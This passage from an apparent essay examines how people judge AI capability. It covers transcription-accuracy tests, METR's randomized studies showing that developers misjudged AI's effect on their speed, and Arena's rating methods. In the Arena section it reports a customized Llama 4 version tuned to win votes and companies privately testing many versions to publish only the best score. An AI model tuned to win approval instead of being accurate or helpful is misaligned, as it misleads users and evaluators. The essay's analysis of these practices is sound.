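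| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.30% | 5.59% | 0.85% | 1.91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.99% | 6.92% | 1.28% | 2.58% |

The October result held up well on the full set. The ten runs add little to what a single run would show, because Humphries had turned off randomness. The scores also depend on the settings. Gemini 3 Pro did best with reasoning set to the minimum, and Humphries warned that the version in Google's ordinary Gemini app was very different.

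Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had withdrawn, and Humphries found Claude Opus 4.8 worse than Opus 4.7. He suspected that the companies were not prioritising historical handwriting.

He got a larger improvement by comparing models. In *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (2026), he started with a Gemini 3 Pro transcription that contained 139 wrong words, not counting errors in capitalization or punctuation. He then marked every place where Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with it. These places made up about 4% of the text, and checking them caught 106 of the errors. In the other 33, all three models had made the same mistake, often by correcting the original spelling, as when they changed "Mooss" to "Moose".

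Such corrections are a typical error for these systems. Humphries classified 61% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors as replacing what was on the page with something more probable. In *WildHandBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 500 handwritten documents, mostly in Chinese, and used a separate language model to judge whether each wrong reading was more probable than the right one. By this measure, likely-sounding substitutions and additions made up 63–91% of the models' errors, compared with 49% of people's. So when a model adds something that isn't on the page, a reasonable first explanation is that it produced a likely completion, even if Gemini 3 later showed that it could do the arithmetic.

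Zhang and colleagues also compared models directly with people, which Humphries did not do. People scored 77.1 out of 100 overall, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, scored 71.9. Gemini was ahead on ordinary text but well behind on tables, where it scored 60.4 and people scored 74.8.

Humphries's low error rates also apply only to documents like his. On the handwritten part of *METATR* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that includes medieval Spanish, Gemini 3 Pro came first with a CER of 28.5%, 17 times its strict rate on his set. It was fair to call transcription "solved" for the English documents he usually works with, but not for handwriting in general.

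### Three letters and fifty documents

Another historian, Dan Cohen, tested Gemini 3 that November on three letters and announced that one of the hardest problems in digital humanities had been solved. A transcription researcher disagreed in *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job* (2025). Cohen had called the first two transcriptions perfect, but the researcher found that one added a word and the other marked a word as crossed out when it wasn't. Gemini stopped partway through the third letter. The first letter was by the mathematician George Boole, and the archive that holds it had put a detailed summary of it online, which might have helped the model.

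Cohen could easily have missed these errors because the transcriptions read well. Humphries and Leddy had a correct transcription of every document, so a program could find each difference whether or not they noticed it. They also used the same documents and scoring for each model, so they could compare its score with earlier results instead of relying on an impression. By November their test was closer to a small benchmark than to an informal expert test.

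The sugar entry was a much less formal test, but it had two of the same advantages. Arithmetic could confirm the answer, just as a program could check the answer to Knuth's network problem. Humphries was also confident that the page was in no model's training data, because he had photographed the undigitised original himself and the museum had catalogued it under the wrong name. He has since published the entry and its solution, so newer models may have been trained on them. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro*, a post about the model's vision, even used a handwritten table from an eighteenth-century Albany merchant as its first example. Repeating the test on a newer model would need a ledger that nobody has put online.

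## Programmers who misjudged how much AI sped them up

Programmers who say that AI saves them an hour a day can't check that figure the way Humphries could check a transcription against the page, because nobody sees how long the same work would have taken without AI. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran an experiment that measured AI's effect on working time and asked programmers to estimate it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that 16 experienced developers believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, when the measured effect was a 19% increase.

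The experiment matters here mainly because expert developers doing their own work still misjudged how AI affected their speed. The slowdown it found does not apply to current tools, which are far more capable.

### A coin flip for every task

The developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for fixing bugs and adding features that they wanted to work on anyway. The experiment had four steps:

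1. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, splitting up any that would take more than about two hours.
2. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. METR flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether to allow AI.
4. The developer did the task and noted the time it took, including any fixes after another contributor had reviewed the code.

When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result.

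| | Effect of allowing AI on working time | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) | 119 minutes |

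### What random assignment reveals

Suppose a programmer fixes a bug in 90 minutes with AI. Whether AI helped depends on how long the same bug would have taken without it, and they can't find out, because they have already fixed it. If they had expected to need two hours, they may conclude that AI saved them 30 minutes, but the bug may just have been easier than it looked.

Comparing many tasks doesn't solve this problem if the programmer chooses when to use AI. People tend to use it on tasks that seem to suit it, and those might have been quicker anyway. If a coin flip decides instead, the choice doesn't depend on how hard the task is. Over enough tasks, those done with AI and those done without it should then be about equally hard, so a difference in their average times is good evidence of AI's effect.

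One developer's experience is not enough to tell whether AI sped up their work. Each developer did about 15 tasks, which varied a lot in length. The forecast times had a standard deviation of roughly two-thirds of their average. With eight tasks where AI was allowed and eight where it wasn't, chance alone would typically make the two averages differ by about a third. Even a developer with a perfect memory could easily have missed a 19% slowdown, which METR found only by pooling everyone's tasks.

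Chance also made the AI tasks slightly harder. Developers had forecast that these would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for the difference with this equation:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and A is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if not. The term ε covers everything else that affects the time. AI changes the time by a factor of e^β, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.174. Without adjusting for the forecasts, the average times differed by 34%. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so it couldn't have influenced them.

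The measured times came mostly from the developers' own notes. Becker and colleagues checked some of them against screen recordings, which gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the notes on the same tasks. The developers could evidently time a single task well, but their overall impression was wrong despite the evidence against it in their own notes.

The evidence that the developers misjudged the size of the effect is stronger than the evidence that they misjudged its direction. The interval only just excludes zero, there were only 16 developers, and a method that allowed for differences between them gave a somewhat wider interval. But the 20% time saving they estimated is far outside the interval. Even if AI increased the time taken by only 2%, they were wrong by 22 percentage points.

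### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other ten.

Four of the five concern the work and how well the models could do it. The developers already knew their projects well, which left less for AI to speed up. The projects were large and complex, and contributors relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where to make a change. The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code.

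The fifth cause was optimism. Developers were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, but they kept using it because they thought it was helping.

The developers knew their work well, which complicates the argument that experts should test models on their own jobs. Goedecke may be right that experts get more out of a model, but they also have less time to save. AI slowed the developers down more on the kinds of tasks they knew well, though the evidence for this is only moderate. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points when using Git, thought AI had saved three hours.

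Developers may have done more work when they had AI, in which case some of the extra time was not wasted. They wrote 47% more lines of code on the AI tasks, relative to how long the work was forecast to take, but this difference could be due to chance, and longer code doesn't necessarily do more. If extra work explained the slowdown, developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks should have been slowed down more than the others, but they were slowed down less.

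### Why they didn't notice

The 21 causes are mostly about the slowdown itself. Becker and colleagues did not separately test why developers failed to notice it, but their interviews and recordings suggest several explanations.

Programmers may have misjudged how much AI sped them up because working with it can be easier without being faster. One developer said that it "felt like less effort", and people may mistake less effort for less time. Another developer noticed no difference, but 69% kept using Cursor after the experiment, so most of them probably found it useful in some way.

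With AI, the programmers also spent less time writing code and searching for information, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. On the tasks with usable recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and about 4% waiting for it. One said he spent the longer waits on Twitter. It is harder to add up small losses like these from memory than to remember saving three hours on an unfamiliar task.

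A quick first draft could have had a similar effect. In METR's preliminary tests, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote the core of a solution for these projects but left out documentation, tests or required formatting. A developer who sees a nearly working solution after a few minutes may feel that most of the work is done, even if the rest takes longer than usual.

Expectations probably mattered too. The developers forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time and later estimated that it had saved 20%, so weeks of experience hardly changed their minds. METR asked for the second estimate as a single figure covering all the tasks, so the developers' earlier beliefs could easily have influenced it.

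Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, blames the misjudgement partly on inexperience with AI. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. However, the slowdown did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer who had reported more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later told METR that they had filled in the form wrongly and had more than 100 hours. Including that person reduced the average gain for experienced users to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show whether practice helps, and nobody tested whether experienced users are better at judging their own speed.

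The developers' judgement was good in other ways. Their forecasts were a useful guide to which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some idea of which tasks suited AI better, though they misjudged when it stopped being worth using. AI did not slow them down on the tasks for which they had forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank.

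Programmers sometimes underestimate the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which people recruited through the freelance site Upwork all did the same short, self-contained task. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%. Programmers' reports therefore can't be corrected by subtracting a standard amount.

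### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

Most of the tasks in METR's experiment date from February and March 2025, before the release of models such as Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. A slowdown with early-2025 tools is very weak evidence of how current tools affect programmers' speed.

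METR started a second experiment in August 2025 to keep up with changes in AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Ten developers from the first experiment and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, with AI again randomly allowed or forbidden for each task.

| | Effect of allowing AI on working time | 95% interval |
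|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The figures for the second experiment suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR also thought its estimates probably understated the time saved, because of choices the developers had made.

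Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Others took part but held tasks back, as 30% to 50% of the developers reported in surveys. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, in case they were randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by declining.

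Randomly assigning tasks makes the AI and no-AI groups comparable only for the tasks that people submit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it, plus two that take 20 hours each without AI and two hours with it. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of two-thirds. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the experiment, METR would measure a saving of 5%. That figure would be correct for the submitted tasks but a poor guide to the developer's work as a whole.

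Similar problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the longest of these tasks, work without AI would have looked faster than it was.

Task times had also become harder to measure. In early 2025 a developer usually stayed with one task, but by the end of the year some were starting an agent on one task and working on another while it ran. If the agent runs for 40 minutes and the developer spends 10 minutes on instructions and checking, the task has taken either 10 minutes or 50, depending on whether the developer counts the agent's running time.

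METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more. It regarded its estimates as a likely lower limit. That is reasonable if one considers only the missing tasks, but the timing problem could distort the result in either direction. Some developers also said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they used AI.

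The developers' refusals are some evidence that the tools had improved, since METR had recruited people for the same arrangement a year earlier. But most of the first group kept using Cursor even though it had slowed them down on average, so wanting to keep a tool doesn't show that it saves time. The first experiment had shown that developers could badly misjudge AI's effect on their speed, and in the second, their beliefs about AI partly determined which tasks METR could measure.

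### What 349 workers reported

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. Their median answer was that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

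The two kinds of answer differ because people with AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. If the chart is only as useful as an hour of the researcher's ordinary work, AI has made the task ten times as fast but added nothing to the value of that hour. Someone who remembers mainly the speed will overestimate the benefit.

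On one question about value, the median worker put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the estimate of the developers in METR's first experiment, who believed at around that time that AI saved them 20% of their time, which is equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. The surveyed workers were different people doing different work, so they may have been right. But both figures are impressions, and METR's measurement contradicted the developers' estimate.

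METR had other reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. Two of the questions about value should have produced roughly matching answers but did not. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

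METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that knowing about the 2025 result made their answers more accurate, but they could also have overcorrected, or their work might suit AI less well. Nobody measured how much AI helped the participants, so the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

Working three times as fast, as in the survey, means spending two-thirds less time on a task, while the returning developers in the second experiment saved 18%. The experiment lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and the survey may have attracted enthusiasts, so the difference doesn't measure how much people exaggerate. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, 2026) reviewed studies of coding assistants and found a similar but less dramatic pattern, with benefits more common in people's perceptions than in objective measurements.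 The studies used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, which makes their results hard to combine into one figure.

### Counting what programmers produce

Companies can avoid both surveys and refusals by counting what their programmers produce. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the amount of finished software increased by less. When programmers used agents, colleagues took longer to review each change and sent more changes back for revision. Programmers who judge AI by how quickly the code gets written can easily miss this extra work, because their colleagues do much of it.

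Results from individual companies also vary. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's use of such tools, notes that some field experiments found a significant increase in the number of code changes developers completed, while others found no significant change.

Counting lines of code is even riskier. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa tried to estimate how much more research this meant. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI speeds up nothing else, a standard economic formula raises the increase in code to the power of one half, which gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research.

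But the new code may be longer without doing more. In METR's first experiment, developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, although the estimate is very imprecise. If the same were true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase would be equivalent to about a 4.4-fold increase, and the formula would give 2.1. Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one quick check. His own central estimate is about 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues disagree.

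METR has tried other approaches that don't require anyone to give up AI. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR studied 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with Claude Code to see whether she could use them to put an upper limit on the time saved. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, describes a small trial in which everyone worked on the same problem, speeding up a program that trains a model. Each person had eight hours of active working time and used one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, which METR assigned at random.

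People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the results that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. There was only one task, so participants couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best, and everyone got a capable model, so they had less reason to refuse to take part. But the comparison is between two models on a single problem, so it doesn't show how much time either model saves over working without AI.

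## Adding up many users' preferences

Pooling many people's judgements removes the errors that differ from person to person but keeps the ones that most of them share. The 20% time saving that METR's developers estimated was an average over 16 people, and it was still wrong because most of them made the same error. Arena, a website that has collected votes on language models since 2023, is a much larger test of whether pooling helps. It began as a PhD project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena.

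### From votes to ratings

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of users' rising standards, describes how someone votes on the site:

1. The visitor types a prompt of their own.
2. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, as "Model A" and "Model B".
3. The visitor can ask follow-up questions, and then votes for one of the answers, calls it a tie or rejects both.
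4. The site reveals the models' names.

Arena uses blind comparison, in which people judge answers without knowing who or what produced them. Its voters therefore can't favour a model for its reputation, whereas Alexander's readers all knew they were judging Claude.

The site then has to turn millions of votes into a ranking. It can't just count wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength, π, and assumes that A beats B with this probability:

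P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If A is three times as strong as B, A should beat B 75% of the time. If B is twice as strong as C, then A is six times as strong as C and should beat it 86% of the time, even if no one has compared A and C directly.

Arena publishes these strengths as ratings, on a scale where multiplying a model's strength by ten adds 400 points. *DSArena* (2026), which describes a smaller arena for data science agents, uses the same constant. The formula for the expected win rate becomes:

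P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the power is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, which gives a win rate of 1/1.56, or about 64%. A model 100 points ahead therefore loses more than a third of its comparisons, if a tie counts as half a win.

The method assumes that the questions stay much the same. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of the site, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) give the example that if Tom beats Susan at chess and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis, Tom should probably beat Ronald at chess, but we can't infer who would win at tennis. Arena's questions have changed a lot. The share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a model that the site retired in 2023 still has a rating based on the earlier mix.

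The visitors, who tend to be developers, also choose the questions. In one published set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of people asked about *Star Trek* and nobody asked about Chaucer. A literature professor could learn more from an evening of asking their own questions than from a million such votes.

### Longer answers and more bullet points

A voter who doesn't know which answer is right may choose the one that looks more thorough. To reduce this effect, the site's researchers added measurements of style to the rating model in 2024, including the length of each answer and its use of headings, lists and bold text. In simplified form:

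log(odds that A wins) = θ_A − θ_B + γ·(s_A − s_B)

Here θ is the logarithm of a model's strength, s measures the style of its answer, and γ is the average effect of style on votes. The site estimates all of these together from the votes.

If voters chose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model that always wrote more than its opponents would be rated about 70 points too high. With the correction, γ accounts for this advantage, so length doesn't raise the model's rating.

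Correcting for style may also remove credit for substance, because an answer can be longer because it explains more. Style features also overlap. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on the French government-backed site Compar:IA, notes that longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text. It also tests whether correcting for style brings a ranking closer to independent measures of ability. No correction can remove an influence that nobody has measured, such as an overconfident tone.

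Arena has had to keep adjusting its rankings. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so in August 2025 the site stopped correcting its search ranking for style by default while it studied the difference. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through and found two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both in May.

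### A version of Llama 4 made to win votes

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high Arena rating for one of them, Maverick. But the version on Arena was not the one people could download. In a statement that Willison reposted, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the Arena version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They changed their policies in response.

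Surge AI, a company that sells human feedback to AI developers, reports that when someone asked this version the time, it replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question.

The votes were real, and no one has shown that the site miscounted them. Voters apparently liked this model's answers. The rating misled readers because they took it as a measure of general ability, and because it belonged to a model they couldn't use.

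Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If every verdict had been simply A or B, random votes would have matched Surge AI's judgments slightly more often. This is hard to reconcile with the Arena founders' finding that its votes agreed well with expert raters. Surge AI has a commercial reason to criticise unpaid voters. Its examples are more useful than its percentage. In one, the winning answer to a question about *The Wizard of Oz* included an invented line for Dorothy.

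Some experienced users already distrusted the ranking. Willison had been suspicious because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he preferred for daily work, was in 20th place. The ranking may have been wrong, or his work may just have been unlike what most voters asked about.

### Private tests and unequal data

Three weeks after the Llama 4 episode, Singh and colleagues published their audit of 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

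The main complaint in "The Leaderboard Illusion" was that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. It found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

Choosing the best score would inflate the rating even if all the versions were the same. Suppose Meta had submitted 27 identical copies, each with a typical random error of 10 points. The highest score would be about 20 points above the true one on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by secretly submitting two copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

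LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was noise. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from noise. The reply also means that the order of the four models between the copies was not meaningful.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena objected that this result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would differ. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said that even this would disappear as new votes came in.

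They were partly discussing different things. New votes correct a score that was high by luck. But if the versions really differ, testing also helps a company find the one voters like best, and new votes will confirm that choice. LMArena regards this as a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model, but it is a benefit only if the qualities that win votes are also the ones people need.

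The other complaint was about data. Companies that run their own models see every prompt the site sends them, and Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the total. These prompts help companies prepare for later ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of Arena data. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

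| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies became much better at the site's kind of question, but no more knowledgeable. LMArena pointed out that a language model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment didn't show that human voters would have preferred the copies' answers. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely match the site's. LMArena's objection is reasonable, because that match might not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data.

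LMArena also said that a policy it had published in March 2024 let any company test privately, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models that year. It promised clearer rules. Since September 2025, if a model was on the site anonymously before its release, the site has marked its score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

### The rankings in 2026

By late 2026 the top models were very close in rating. The table uses ratings for the week of 16–22 November from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The values in the last column come from the rating formula.

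| Place | Model | Rating | How often the top model should beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 | 52% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | 53% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | 1488 | 56% |

A typical visitor who compared the top-ranked model with the 22nd would prefer the 22nd, or have no preference, almost half the time. The site's margins of error are small because it has so many votes. IT之家 reported that Opus 4.6 had 72,099 votes and a margin of 4 points in September. More votes would separate the models more precisely, but wouldn't make the differences more noticeable to users.

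The order also doesn't follow release dates. Opus 4.6, the February model that solved Knuth's problem, had the same rating as Fable 5.2, which joined the ranking that week. A week earlier, IT之家 had listed the newer Opus 4.8 in 27th place, with Opus 4.6 in the top eight. Either Anthropic's later models are no better at what Arena's visitors ask, or many of those questions are too easy to show the improvement. If the questions are too easy, that would be a form of saturation, though voters rather than an answer key would set the limit.

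Arena has tried to solve this by separating out harder questions. Arena Expert, launched in November 2025, uses only the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the expert and overall rankings a month later. Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were almost level overall, at 1460 and 1465. On expert prompts they scored 1545 and 1440, so Claude should win about 65% of the time against Grok.

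LMArena attributes the wider gap to experts' higher standards. But the site selects the prompts, and nothing in its changelog suggests that it checks voters' qualifications. Its help page says "expert contributors" wrote the prompts, but this seems to be a loose description of the same method. A demanding question about contract law could come from a lawyer or a student. The gap could therefore be due to harder questions, better-informed voters or both.

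The site has also begun to rely less on votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks agents partly by what happens during real work, such as whether users download the resulting files or ask for another attempt. These measures have needed corrections too. Until September, one gave credit only when a model fixed a mistake a user had pointed out, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit.

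### One ranking for people who want different things

A single rating also hides differences between users. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses about 128,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate what people value in an answer. The paper then simulates a service that gets answers from ten models and shows each user the one they are likely to prefer.

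A service that picks a model for each prompt, based only on the prompt, would beat the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% of the time. If it also used the user's tastes, it would win 65% of the time, and no model would supply more than 29% of its answers. The models it chose using both had a lower average benchmark score than Gemini, 63 against 70. These win rates are predictions from the estimated tastes, and much better models have come out since. The results still suggest that an expert who disagrees with the ranking may simply want something different from the average voter.

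Itay Itzhak and colleagues studied these differences directly in *From Feelings to Metrics*. They first surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them AI specialists or other technical users. Of them, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When judging answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the answer fitted into their work. People who volunteer for such a survey probably test models more than most, so the 82% is weak evidence about users in general.

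The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, choosing them for variety.

To see how much each user's own questions and standards can change the result, the researchers invented four users, from a beginner who wants clear explanations to an advanced developer who wants concise code. They took short programming problems from existing benchmarks and had a language model rewrite each one as each user might ask it. Other language models then compared the answers from the user's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won automatically.

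The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download.

| User | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user | Rewritten, with neither model as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% | 72% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% | 53% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% | 20% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% | 40% |

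The beginner's result reversed because the two models answer differently by default. GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained like a tutor. GPT-5.1 also gave explanations once the prompt asked for them. The original 3% therefore reflected its default style, much as Sonnet 4.5's failures on the car wash question reflected a prompt. Even adding a word or two to the prompt, such as asking for a "simple" function, raised the figure to 16%.

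Similarly, when Fradkin and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro what a user liked, they estimated that the user would prefer the new answer to the original 68% of the time. People could remove some of the differences they notice between models by adding a sentence of instructions.

The exact figures in the vibe-testing study are uncertain, because language models did most of the judging. Two of the three judges, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, were partly assessing their own answers. The last column of the table leaves out their votes, so it relies on a single small model, Qwen3-14B. In another run, a different model rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 did not judge. GPT-5.1 then won 40% of the beginner's comparisons, which is still much higher than its 4% on the original prompts but no longer a majority.

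Six graduate students checked some of the judgements. On the original prompts they agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the language models 89%. On the rewritten prompts these figures fell to 40% and 50%. The students saw only a few such examples, and some admitted to skimming the long answers. Itzhak and colleagues call this part of the check inconclusive. Real beginners might share the judges' preference for GPT-5.1, or only language models might have it. The study also covers only short coding tasks with a single reply, whereas people who vibe-test a model often work with it for hours.

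### The preferred answer and the correct one

In most of these comparisons, both programs worked. When the researchers counted these as ties, about 94% of the comparisons on the original prompts were ties. On the beginner's rewritten prompts, 86% were ties, and counting them this way lowered GPT-5.1's win rate from 77% to 10%. Nearly all of its advantage therefore came from how it presented a correct solution. Preference is a sensible way to choose between two correct answers, and a beginner who can't follow a working program has good reason to prefer one with an explanation.

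Voting is much less reliable when one answer is wrong and the voter can't tell. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer. If ChatGPT's invented chapter list for *The Haj* had appeared on Arena beside an honest "I'm not sure", many voters would probably have chosen the list.

Pooling more votes makes the result more certain but not more accurate when each voter is likely to prefer the wrong answer. If each voter has a 60% chance of preferring it, a majority of 101 voters will prefer it about 98% of the time. Professionals who grade answers blind can avoid this problem only because they know enough to spot the mistake.

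Arena's voters do seem to notice many mistakes, or at least signs of them. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model score the accuracy of every answer in their sample, and found that accuracy affected votes more than any other feature they measured, including length. But users varied widely in how much weight they gave it. The scores are also only a model's estimates. When a stronger model rescored some of the answers, its ratings of low, medium or high accuracy matched the originals about 81% of the time.

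Even a perfect ranking of models by accuracy would be a limited guide to whether a particular answer is accurate. In the same data, differences between the models' averages explained only 9% of the variation in accuracy. The rest was variation among answers from the same model, partly because some questions are harder than others. Someone who switches to the top-rated model will still get some wrong answers and can't tell from the rating which ones they are.

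## Staff opinion as evidence in a company's safety decisions

In February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on the opinions of 16 employees to decide which safeguards a new model needed, whereas Arena ranks models by the opinions of millions of visitors.

Several AI companies have policies that promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerned AI research. The company worried that a model able to do this research by itself could speed up AI development until the company's methods for assessing risk no longer worked. Until early 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". When a model crossed it, the company had to meet a security standard, which it already applied to its best models, and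 explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals that nobody intended. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed the threshold.

### Tests that stopped being useful

Anthropic used to use automated tests to decide whether a model could replace a junior researcher. A model that failed short tasks any junior researcher could do clearly couldn't replace one. Passing proved much less, because the tasks took hours, while the job consists of weeks of loosely defined work with colleagues. Once models began to pass, Anthropic could no longer use the tests to rule out that they could do the job.

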